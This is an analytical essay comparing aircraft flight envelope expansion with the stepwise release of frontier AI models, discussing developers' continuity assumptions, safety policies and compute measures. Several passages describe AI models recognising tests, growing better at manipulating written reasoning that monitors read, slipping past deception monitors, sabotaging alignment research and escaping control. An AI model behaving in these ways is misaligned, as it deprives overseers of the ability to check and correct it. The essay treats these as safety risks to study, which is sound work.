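# Whether frontier AI capability increases can be sequenced like flight envelope expansion

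## How envelope expansion works and why it has been proposed for AI

Envelope expansion is a method of flight testing in which a team first flies a new aircraft in conditions where it is very probably safe, then moves in small steps towards the limits of the design. The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes within which pilots may fly the aircraft. It has physical limits because flying too fast can break the structure, flying too slowly makes the wings stall, meaning they no longer produce enough lift, and above a certain altitude the air is too thin to support the aircraft.

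Some AI developers and safety writers describe a similar process for AI, in which developers release a modest system, see how it behaves, and release a stronger one if nothing alarming happens. Test pilots also advance in steps, but they write down what they expect to see before each step and stop when they are wrong. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on practices like these.

### Clearing an aircraft in steps

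Flight testing begins in the conditions where engineers have most confidence in the design and in their calculations. *The Right Stuff for AI* (December 2023), by Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, calls these conditions the "heart of the envelope". In a typical start, O'Connor writes, the team runs the aircraft along the ground at low and then high speed. The first flight is often only a take-off, a short circuit around the airfield and a landing. Amateur builders follow the same pattern. *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, advice from EAA, an American association of people who build and fly their own aircraft, tells them that a first flight shows only that the machine flies and is reasonably controllable. It advises spending the next 25 to 40 hours, inside an assigned test area, gradually finding out the rest.

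Envelope expansion is made up of test points, each a planned condition at which the team tests and measures the aircraft. *Test Point Flow*, an appendix on flight test procedure, divides a test point into a setup that brings the aircraft to the right condition, a procedure that produces the data, and a recovery that returns the aircraft safely to normal operation. The team therefore plans the recovery before the pilot flies the test point.

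Before the flight, engineers use a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate what the test point should show. Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points*, give a textbook example, the quick nodding of the nose that follows when a pilot moves the elevator, the control surface on the tail. For small movements the nodding obeys the equation

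α″ = −kα − dα′ + eδ

Here α is the angle at which the wing meets the air, measured from its value in steady flight; α′ is the rate at which that angle changes, α″ is its acceleration, and δ is the deflection of the elevator. The number k measures how strongly the air pushes the nose back to where it was, d measures how strongly the air resists the movement, and e measures how powerful the elevator is. The nodding therefore has a natural frequency of √k and a damping ratio of d/(2√k), which determines how soon it dies away.

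A very crude model, a wing and a tail joined by a rigid rod, is enough to calculate k and therefore the frequency at which the nose will nod. It can't be used to calculate d, which engineers need to predict how soon the nodding will stop. Computer simulations of the airflow over the whole aircraft provide both numbers. With either model, a prediction holds only for a particular combination of speed, air pressure, angle and control position, which the pilot has to reproduce in flight. If the pilot misses it, the team has no matching prediction and usually discards the measurement.

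That makes the method slow. Harp and colleagues cite a major US Air Force programme in which envelope expansion took about six years. Testing the structure alone required 2,199 test points, and pilots flew 13,500 manoeuvres to complete them, about six attempts for each point. They regard most of that effort as waste, and propose building the model directly from everything the aircraft does in flight, including attempts that narrowly miss a test point, so that pilots need not hit each point exactly. They also observe that a successful test point checks the model thoroughly, but only at one spot. Nobody flies every combination of speed and height. Engineers trust the model between test points because they understand the physics well enough to expect similar results in neighbouring conditions. Where they understand it less well, they put the points closer together.

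After the flight, or increasingly during it, the team compares the result with the prediction. Testing stops if the two differ by more than a limit agreed beforehand, called a continuation criterion. *Outcome-Based Framework for Online Model Validation and Risk Awareness* (Jurado and McGehee, 2022) mentions a limit of two degrees on the angle at which an aircraft slips sideways through the air. It notes that such figures are partly a matter of custom, since test organisations derive them from their own past practice. Fixing the limit in advance still prevents a team under pressure to finish from deciding, after a surprising result, that the difference was small enough to continue.

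### An illustration with speed steps

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team wants to clear an aircraft up to its design speed of 260 knots and has already flown it safely at 140. The main danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear off a wing or tail within seconds. At each new speed, the team shakes the wing slightly and measures the damping as a percentage. A higher percentage means the vibration dies away faster. At zero it persists, and below zero it grows. The team agrees to continue only while the measured damping is no more than 0.5 percentage points below the prediction.

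| Speed (knots) | Predicted damping | Measured damping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 5.0% | 5.1% | Continue |
| 180 | 4.5% | 4.4% | Continue |
| 200 | 4.0% | 3.7% | Continue |
| 220 | 3.5% | 2.3% | Stop and slow down |

At 220 knots the vibration still dies away, and a pilot might notice nothing, but damping is 1.2 points below the prediction, so the engineers' model is wrong about something. The measurements are worrying even without the prediction, because damping fell by 0.7 points in each of two steps and then by 1.4. If the fall doubled again, damping at 240 knots would be −0.5%, and the aircraft would be in flutter.

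The pilot slows to 200 knots, where the team has good data. The engineers look for the fault in the model, correct it, and make new predictions, perhaps for steps of five knots instead of twenty. They may also conclude that the aircraft will never safely reach 260 knots and set a lower speed limit for it in service. A team with the same model and criterion that had gone directly from 200 knots to 240 would have discovered the error when the aircraft began to flutter.

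Real programmes show the same concern with the outer steps. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, draw on US Air Force and NASA experience at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They write that the first flight is generally the least risky for an aircraft's structure, because the team stays well within the limits it has calculated. Risk tends to rise later, near the edges of the envelope, where margins are thinner and manoeuvres are harder to fly. In their survey of 26 serious test accidents, none of those to which structural failure contributed happened within an aircraft's first 40 flights. The sample is small, but it fits their account.

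Test teams therefore build in pauses. Hashii and Thompson give the example of a team that stops after testing to 80% of the load the design allows and reviews what it has learned before going on to 100%. For fast programmes, where several teams may fly more than once a day, they recommend fixed points at which engineers must finish analysing the data before any more flights. During a flight, engineers in a control room watch the measurements as they arrive, to keep the aircraft within its safety limits or to predict the next test point from the one in progress.

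The method also works for unfamiliar designs, up to a point. *Flight Test Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft*, by Hicks, Cooper and Sefic, describes the testing of an American research aircraft that combined forward-swept wings with many other advanced technologies, a configuration nobody had flown before. The engineers were especially concerned that the air might twist the wings further than their stiffness could resist, and that the airframe was highly unstable. They could identify both dangers before the first flight and knew which measurements would warn of them.

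### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the first stage of making one, usually called pre-training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting text and other data. In the second stage, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards it for responses that people or other AI systems prefer, and trains it on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming. Much of what users recognise as the model's character and competence comes from this second stage.

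Then the developer evaluates the model, partly to find out whether it could do serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several common approaches. One is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on, say, questions about biology, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous in that respect. In flight test terms, this comparison can show that a model is inside the envelope that earlier models have cleared. It can't expand the envelope, because it can't show that a model that scores higher than all its predecessors is safe. Another approach is to test directly for abilities that experts think would remove a "bottleneck" for someone trying to cause severe harm.

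Developers publish safety policies that tie decisions to these results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without new safeguards, and set conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans.

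Developers can also release a model in stages. *Staged release*, an essay on the practice, recounts how OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full one with 1.5 billion in November. For later models, the essay tentatively suggests that developers instead start by offering the model to few users, or without the tools that make it most powerful, and use that period to find and fix problems. Some models stay at the limited stage. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from public release and offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Metavert's *Frontier AI Models*.

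The process continues after general access. A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and on how long it is allowed to run, and both can change after release. Developers also keep training their models. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, trained a model specifically to do better, and turned failures seen in real use into new tests. It also set up a system to monitor the model while it works.

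A developer might therefore increase two different things in steps. One is the ability of the models from each generation to the next. The other is exposure, meaning how much a given model is allowed to do, which includes how many people use it, with what permissions, for how long, and how independently of human approval. Flight testers normally increase only something like exposure, as when they fly the same aircraft at 200 knots and then at 220. A new frontier model is in some respects more like a new aircraft than a new test point.

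### O'Connor's proposal

O'Connor's article in the defence publication *Breaking Defense* is an early and explicit statement of the analogy, and it draws on more of aviation than envelope expansion. O'Connor wants AI developers to share what they learn about failures until the lessons become measurable standards, as happened with military aircraft handling, where the standard covers the pilot and the machine together. O'Connor also wants them to test AI in realistic use. Once ordinary testing has established that a system works as planned, testers should push its limits carefully, starting from the conditions they trust most.

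In O'Connor's account, an AI system's envelope would define where people should use the system and which behaviours are acceptable. Software could enforce those limits or alert an operator when the system crosses one. Where software can't do this, human procedures could reduce the harm. Testers would have to keep checking the limits, and the assumptions behind them, as the system and its surroundings changed.

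O'Connor acknowledges several difficulties. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system goes on learning or modifies itself. The same input can also produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see, so undesired behaviour may occur well inside the supposed limits. This last problem is the most damaging to the flight method, which relies on the aircraft doing much the same thing the next time. If a system might not, one good result is weak evidence, and testers need to repeat the test many times and make a statistical claim instead of a single comparison.

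O'Connor leaves open why AI systems are so hard to characterize. The difficulty may be inherent in the systems, or testers may lack the right instruments, or the field may lack aviation's decades of experience. The answer matters because better instruments and more experience will come with effort and time, while a difficulty inherent in the systems might remain. O'Connor takes some hope from medicine, which has learned to test treatments on the human body without fully understanding it. This is a fair reply to the worry about opacity, but it helps less with an envelope that moves, because the human body stays much the same from one trial to the next.

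The article is a short opinion piece that leaves the central engineering questions unanswered: which quantity testers should raise, how large each step should be, and what result should make them stop. O'Connor's examples also concern a single system put to increasingly demanding use. Developers who release a stronger model every few months need an argument about the series of models as well, which O'Connor does not give.

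Aircraft testing is also backed by rules on what manufacturers have to show, which an AI developer can't reproduce by adopting the test procedure. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study of civil aircraft that Microsoft commissioned, Paul Alp gives four purposes of testing: to develop a design, to verify that it works and is robust, to show a regulator that it meets the required standards, and to confirm that each aircraft built matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Testing is therefore closely tied to legal approval. Manufacturers may also seek approval through analysis, inspection or earlier findings about similar designs, but the rules still define what they have to show. In frontier AI, the developers themselves largely write the capability thresholds against which they test.

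Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises studies of eight fields, including civil aviation. Strict testing before deployment, as in aviation, gives strong assurance but is costly and slow to adapt. It also depends on decades of technical standards, which often grew out of well-documented failures. Microsoft concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly. It finds genome editing and nanoscience instructive for general-purpose technologies because their risks also vary widely by application and are hard to assess without a particular use in mind. This is a problem for any AI envelope that is defined for a model without regard to how people use it.

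### What the method relies on

Envelope expansion works for aircraft because several conditions hold at once. Testers seldom need to state them, since most follow from the physics of flight or from how engineers build aircraft, but it is an open question whether each one holds for AI.

1. There is a control parameter, a quantity that testers can raise by small chosen amounts and on which the risk depends. In the flutter example it is speed, and the pilot has a throttle. For AI the candidates include the computation used in training, the measured ability of the finished model, and the model's exposure.
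2. The space is bounded and has few dimensions. A test team can draw its envelope on a chart, with a design limit at the edge, and can cover it with a couple of thousand test points. If AI ability consists of very many separate skills with no known upper limit, no number of tests would cover it.
3. The steps are small compared with the margin that remains. This requires more than caution. A small increase in the control parameter must also produce a small change in behaviour, or the team may pass from a safe condition to a disastrous one in a single careful step.
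4. Engineers have a model that predicts the next result, including the result that matters for safety. Without a prediction a team can still go slowly, but a result such as 2.3% damping looks harmless, and there is no continuation criterion for it to violate.
5. The system behaves the same when tested as it does in service. No aircraft flies more gently because there are instruments on board. An AI model may be able to recognise a test, and its good results would then be weaker evidence about its conduct elsewhere.
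6. There is a way back. The pilot slows down, the loads fall, and the aircraft is again in a condition that the team has already cleared. A developer can withdraw a model or restrict its use, but that may not reverse what the model, or the people who had access to it, have already done.

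## The assumption of continuity in developers' deployment policies

A flight test team that has cleared an aircraft at 180 knots expects similar behaviour at 200, because it knows how the forces on the aircraft change with speed. An AI developer needs a comparable reason to expect that what it learns from its current model will apply to the next one. The usual reason is the continuity premise, the assumption that AI capability grows without large jumps as its inputs (mainly computation, data and research effort) grow. Developers rely on this premise when they practise iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems and using what they learn from each release to make the next one safer.

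OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each built a version of this idea into their plans. They differ in what they assume about AI and in how much they conclude from those assumptions.

### What the developers assume

In 2023 OpenAI set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and governments would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also hoped to gain experience by releasing weaker versions first, so that it would not have only "one shot to get it right". It distrusted planning without such experience because most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong.

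At this stage, gradual progress was partly a goal. OpenAI thought that a slower approach to superhuman AI would be easier to make safe, and that the leading developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, because AI might accelerate its own development. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. It gave examples of these dangers, including help to malicious users, but did not specify how to measure whether they outweighed the benefits.

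By 2025 OpenAI was stating continuity as a belief about how AI develops. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two worlds. In a "discontinuous" world, AI goes in one leap from solving toy problems to transforming society, and developers can practice for the leap only by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second, and that deployment helps safety if the second is right.

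In the same statement, OpenAI calls insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which is in some tension with this conclusion. It also says that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable. In that case, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

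*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) states the premise most exactly. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The paper deliberately assumes nothing about calendar time, because AI systems that do AI research might accelerate progress enormously. A leap in capabilities within a single year would be consistent with the assumption if research effort had leapt as well.

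Shah and colleagues infer from this that their safety methods need to work only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems. The developer can test the methods again as it goes. If it sees that models are becoming better at cyberattacks, for example, it can improve its detection of misuse before they become dangerous. The less predictable the improvements are, the wider the safety margins have to be, and in the extreme case adequate protection would be impractical for any company. Shah and colleagues also say they would have to rethink their approach if a fundamentally different way of building AI replaced the present one.

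Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) argues that risk governance should be "iterative" because the company can't anticipate which safety measures will suit models far beyond the current frontier. Anthropic will instead measure its models regularly and adjust, which makes sense only if models don't change too much between measurements. Similarly, in its main capability assessment, the company judges whether a model is unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, provided there are no "surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model.

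Anthropic repeated the principle on its policy page in May 2026, but has changed much of the policy around it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the company writes that it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety at that point. This is candid, but a continuation criterion has to be set before the results are in, and this argument would be made afterwards.

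The commitment to stop has changed too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that in the first version of the policy Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace. Flight test teams do not have this problem, because slowing down at 220 knots makes the aircraft safer whatever a rival manufacturer is doing.

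OpenAI has become less confident that it can predict what its models will do. In 2025 the company justified iterative deployment by the steady progress of AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes that the emergent behaviours of AI will become "increasingly difficult to predict", and gives this as a reason to advance carefully and deploy iteratively. He also expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Unpredictability is a good reason to watch each model closely, but it also gives the company less reason to expect that it will learn much about the next model by studying the current one.

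### Surprises that a developer could absorb

Shah and colleagues accept some sudden, unpredictable improvements, provided these are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model must not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, because, they argue, the most worrying harms require complex plans that an unreliable model would fail to complete. They limit frequency because a company can mount an emergency effort for an occasional surprise but not for a constant stream of them. They limit generality because a leap in one ability does less damage if the model still lacks the others that a harmful project needs.

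Whether an increase meets the condition on size depends heavily on what the developer measures. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, errors are independent, and the model can't correct them. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the plan about 12% of the time. If it improves to 99% per step, it completes the plan about 82% of the time. A developer that tested only single steps would see a rise of nine percentage points and might not consider it a surprise.

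The condition on generality is also less reassuring than it appears. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) points out that AI doesn't have to exceed every human ability to become very dangerous, only enough of them. A model that already has most of what an attacker needs could become dangerous through one narrow improvement that removes the last bottleneck.

Some surprises may come from outside the company. Shah and colleagues mention that someone could discover a much better way to prompt or equip a model already in use. If the technique works with ordinary access, users would suddenly have abilities that no safety test had covered, and the developer would be at a new test point without having taken a step.

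These conditions describe what must be true of the world for DeepMind's approach to work. They are not continuation criteria, because they don't specify a result at which the company would stop. The paper comes closest to a numerical threshold in its review of past evidence, which treats a rise from chance performance to above 90% in a single increase in scale as the kind of jump that should worry a developer, and finds few examples.

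### Three things that continuity can mean

Discussions of continuity often move between three claims:

- Smoothness in inputs: a small increase in computation, data or research effort produces a small increase in capability.
- Smoothness in time: capability rises by small amounts from one month, or one release, to the next.
- Transfer of safety lessons: what a developer learns about controlling one model remains true of its successor.

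Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities increase smoothly with inputs such as computation. The gradual transition OpenAI wants must be gradual over time, because institutions take months or years to adapt. OpenAI's claim that deploying one system helps make the next one safe also requires that lessons from the first apply to the second. Even good evidence that capabilities increase smoothly with inputs would not establish that they will increase gradually over time or that those lessons will transfer.

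The gap between inputs and time appears in a simple model of research that Shah and colleagues take from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, A′ the rate at which it rises, and I the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

A′/A = θ · I^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then better software also means more research effort, so that I = cA. The equation becomes

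A′ = θc^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

When λ is greater than β, each doubling of research effort takes less time than the one before. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose λ exceeds β by 1, which is a strong feedback, and the first doubling takes two years. After t years, research effort is then 1/(1 − t/4) times its starting level. Suppose also that each doubling adds one point to the ability of the best model, and that the developer releases a model every six months.

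| Years since start | Research effort | Ability (points) | Gain since last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Ability never jumps relative to research effort, because each doubling of effort always adds one point. But the last release in the table brings about five times the gain of the first, though each follows a six-month interval. The formula gives no finite answer at four years, so something it leaves out, such as the time that experiments take, would have to slow progress before then.

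How realistic this is depends on the ratio of λ to β. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, which has the best data. This is slightly below 1, the value at which this kind of acceleration begins. The median estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but they are too uncertain to settle the question. The model leaves out the computation that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds the stock of chips fixed, which biases them downward.

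Research effort has already begun to grow in this way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every human working day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This means that research effort can now grow faster than a company can hire, though the figure doesn't measure the speed of progress, because a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a researcher's. In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported the company's view that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years.

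Anthropic watches for a break in the trend over time. One of the thresholds in its 2026 policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that automated research could plausibly explain. If computation and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled rate would be two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. The company would compare the new rate with the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. A test team could use a criterion like this, but by the time a company observes a doubled rate, it has less time to respond than before.

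DeepMind's answer to acceleration is to accelerate safety work as well. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems would by then do much of the planning and monitoring, so a capability jump that was sudden in calendar time would be ordinary relative to the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it. This reply is coherent, but it works only if the developer can trust those AI systems, which depends on whether safety lessons transfer.

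Smooth change in the inputs does not guarantee transfer either, because a quantity can change smoothly and still pass a point where its effect reverses. In the flutter example, the wing's vibrations died away at every speed the team tested. If damping had kept falling, they would not have died away at 240 knots, even though nothing the team measured would have jumped.

Suppose that a developer checks a model's work with a monitor that catches any deception below a certain level of skill, and that models become more skilful in equal small steps. For several generations the monitor catches every attempt, and the developer concludes that monitoring works. Then one more small step takes the model past that level, and the monitor is no longer reliable. The developer cannot foresee this from the record of success unless it has also measured how narrowly the monitor succeeded each time.

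Pachocki describes a milder case from OpenAI's own models. The company monitors them partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. Its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. The decline is gradual and OpenAI has noticed it, which is how a method based on small steps ought to work. But Pachocki also writes that the company has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations. Without one, OpenAI can't calculate when this monitoring will fail, even though it can see it becoming less reliable.

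### Iterative deployment as prediction and checking

On the optimistic reading, a developer that deploys iteratively is doing what test pilots do. It estimates the next model's capabilities from existing trends, prepares safeguards for them, releases the model and checks where it differs from the estimate. Shah and colleagues come closest to describing the full cycle. They want developers to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds, so that safeguards are ready in time, and to use experience to expose assumptions that fail only as capabilities improve. They also value release as a way to measure capabilities, because a model's many users are likely to discover an ability that the company has missed. Altman calls iterative deployment one of the most important things that OpenAI has worked out.

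OpenAI drew the same conclusion in July 2026 after pausing a model in limited internal use that had failed in ways the company's evaluations had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI, 2026). This is good evidence for starting with limited access, but weaker evidence for relying on prediction, because OpenAI learned of the failures by watching the model, not by comparing its behaviour with a forecast. A flight test team would credit its control room with catching such a problem but would still count it as a failure of its calculations.

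The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the assumption of continuity but, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, still supports iterative deployment for present models, given proper precautions. He thinks it can be "great", provided the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also thinks a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can be much more aggressive than one that publishes the model for anyone to copy, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

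Mowshowitz rejects the assumption that there will be no abrupt changes. Several past OpenAI systems, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, felt to Mowshowitz like plausible cases of discontinuous progress. The more important changes may come later, at points where safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. Mowshowitz expects the two to coincide because greater capability could cause both. If that is right, developers would learn the least from experience with weaker models when they most needed it.

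Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. A developer can make the steps smaller by releasing models more often or by widening access to a single model in stages, but both slow it down relative to its competitors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objects in the same article that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it.

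### Whether a predictable path is a safe one

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's 2025 statement is *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The response does not represent the views of the whole institute.

The MIRI researcher first explains that forecasters call progress "continuous" when a new observation fits the trend one would have drawn from past data, however fast the change is. OpenAI expects AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, which the researcher finds reasonable but hard to describe as gradual. If a developer can predict only that the situation will become extremely dangerous, the prediction doesn't make anyone safer.

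In this objection, the researcher reads slightly too much into OpenAI's words, taking the company to be predicting centuries of change within a few years. OpenAI wrote that the transformation would start within a few years and did not say when it would be complete. Predictability also has some value for safety. Engineers who can calculate the speed at which flutter begins can keep the aircraft below it, but the calculation helps only because they are willing to do so. A forecast of danger is of little use to a developer that would release the next model regardless, so the researcher's point holds against any policy without a credible commitment to stop.

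OpenAI also wrote that it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment as well as from theoretical principles. The MIRI researcher replies that theory already gives grounds for caution, because more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. As evidence, the researcher cites the many large animal species that died out over the last 50,000 years at about the time humans reached their regions. The researcher argues that scientists need not confirm what they already have reason to believe by running an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. The researcher compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with old advertisements in which tobacco and oil companies stressed how much science had yet to establish.

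In its statement, OpenAI proposes tests before deployment, experiments in secure environments, and safeguards against risks that have not yet appeared, as well as learning from released models. OpenAI and the MIRI researcher disagree about how much weight to give a theoretical argument that nobody can turn into a calculation. Flight engineers will refuse to fly an aircraft at a speed where their equations predict flutter, even if no aircraft of that design has ever fluttered. But no equation gives the level of ability at which an AI system would escape human control. The MIRI researcher sees this as a reason to stop until someone understands the problem better, while OpenAI sees it as a reason to gather evidence from systems it believes are well short of that level.

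The MIRI researcher's last argument is against that belief. OpenAI hopes that powerful AI will help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. According to the researcher, nobody knows how capable a model must be to do this, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, how far apart those two levels are, or whether they are meaningfully different. Continuity doesn't remove the risk, because capabilities that increase smoothly may still reach the dangerous level first. The researcher therefore wants OpenAI to show that its plan is safe, and objects to making critics show that it is unsafe.

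OpenAI concedes that its hope is "not yet proven". Shah and colleagues give a better reply. They describe a process they call bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. Each model then needs only to be good enough to align a slightly stronger successor, rather than solve the whole problem, and small steps make that easier. But the first helper must be aligned. Shah and colleagues accept that access controls and monitoring, their second line of defence, would help much less here, because a misaligned model could sabotage research that people find hard to check.

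OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. He does not go nearly as far as the MIRI researcher, and he still sees defence against other people's AI as a strong argument for building smarter models. But he accepts that the level of confidence in safety should limit the size and speed of the next step.

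### What the release of GPT-2 showed

The 2025 statement also started an argument about the history of GPT-2's release. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, at the start of the staged release, it held back the full version and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. Nolan writes that many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

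OpenAI now says it treated a modest system with "outsized caution" in this episode, and presents that as an example of thinking suited to a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release and later led policy research at the company, disputes that account. In the remarks Nolan quotes, Brundage says the release of GPT-2 was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, and many security experts thanked it for its caution. According to Brundage, none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

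Brundage has the better case on the history. A company that expected one sudden leap to decide everything would have had little reason to publish four sizes of the same model and observe what people did with each. OpenAI once cited the GPT-2 release as an example of the opposite of its present approach, iterative deployment. Altman has since partly come around to Brundage's view, writing in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

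The lack of serious harm does not show that the caution was a mistake. OpenAI could not have known the outcome beforehand, and a sensible first step usually turns out to be harmless. Mowshowitz puts this more strongly, arguing that publishing the full model immediately, as critics wanted, would have tested the same theory with no way to turn the model off. GPT-2 is still only modest evidence for staged release. A few months without visible misuse show little about a harm that is hard to observe, and a general worry about abusive text provides no figure to compare with the outcome.

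Brundage is more concerned that OpenAI's version of the story seems to set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns look alarmist and the company keeps releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's promise to act before risks fully appear conflicts with that burden of proof, but Brundage has identified a real weakness in learning from uneventful releases. The first three flutter tests were also uneventful, and they did not show that small steps were unnecessary.

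## Training compute as the quantity to increase in steps

A developer that wants to strengthen its models in small steps needs a way to measure the size of each step. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to airspeed. The developer can set it to almost any value and knows roughly what it will be before training starts. Anthropic built its first safety policy around steps in training compute and kept a version of them for more than two years.

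### Training compute and effective compute

Engineers commonly estimate the computation that pre-training needs with the formula

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

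This count doesn't reflect better methods. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the operations, the next model can be considerably stronger at the same count. Effective compute corrects for this. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement a developer would get by giving the baseline model K times as much training compute.

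To estimate it, a developer can train several baseline models of different sizes and measure their loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls along a smooth curve towards a floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distance above the floor is

E = C^(−0.1)

where C is computation relative to the last model, so that the last model has E = 1. The new model uses twice the computation and better algorithms, and reaches E = 0.87. The baseline would have needed C = 0.87^(−10), or about 4, to do as well. Effective compute has risen fourfold, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from extra computation and half from better algorithms. The curve is so flat that an error of 1% in E changes the answer by about 10%.

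A developer chooses the raw number of operations in advance but can only forecast effective compute until it has a model, or part of one, to measure. Raw compute is more like the throttle position, and effective compute the airspeed reading.

The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, no single factor converts better algorithms into an equivalent amount of computation. The models tested had at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for large models are extrapolations.

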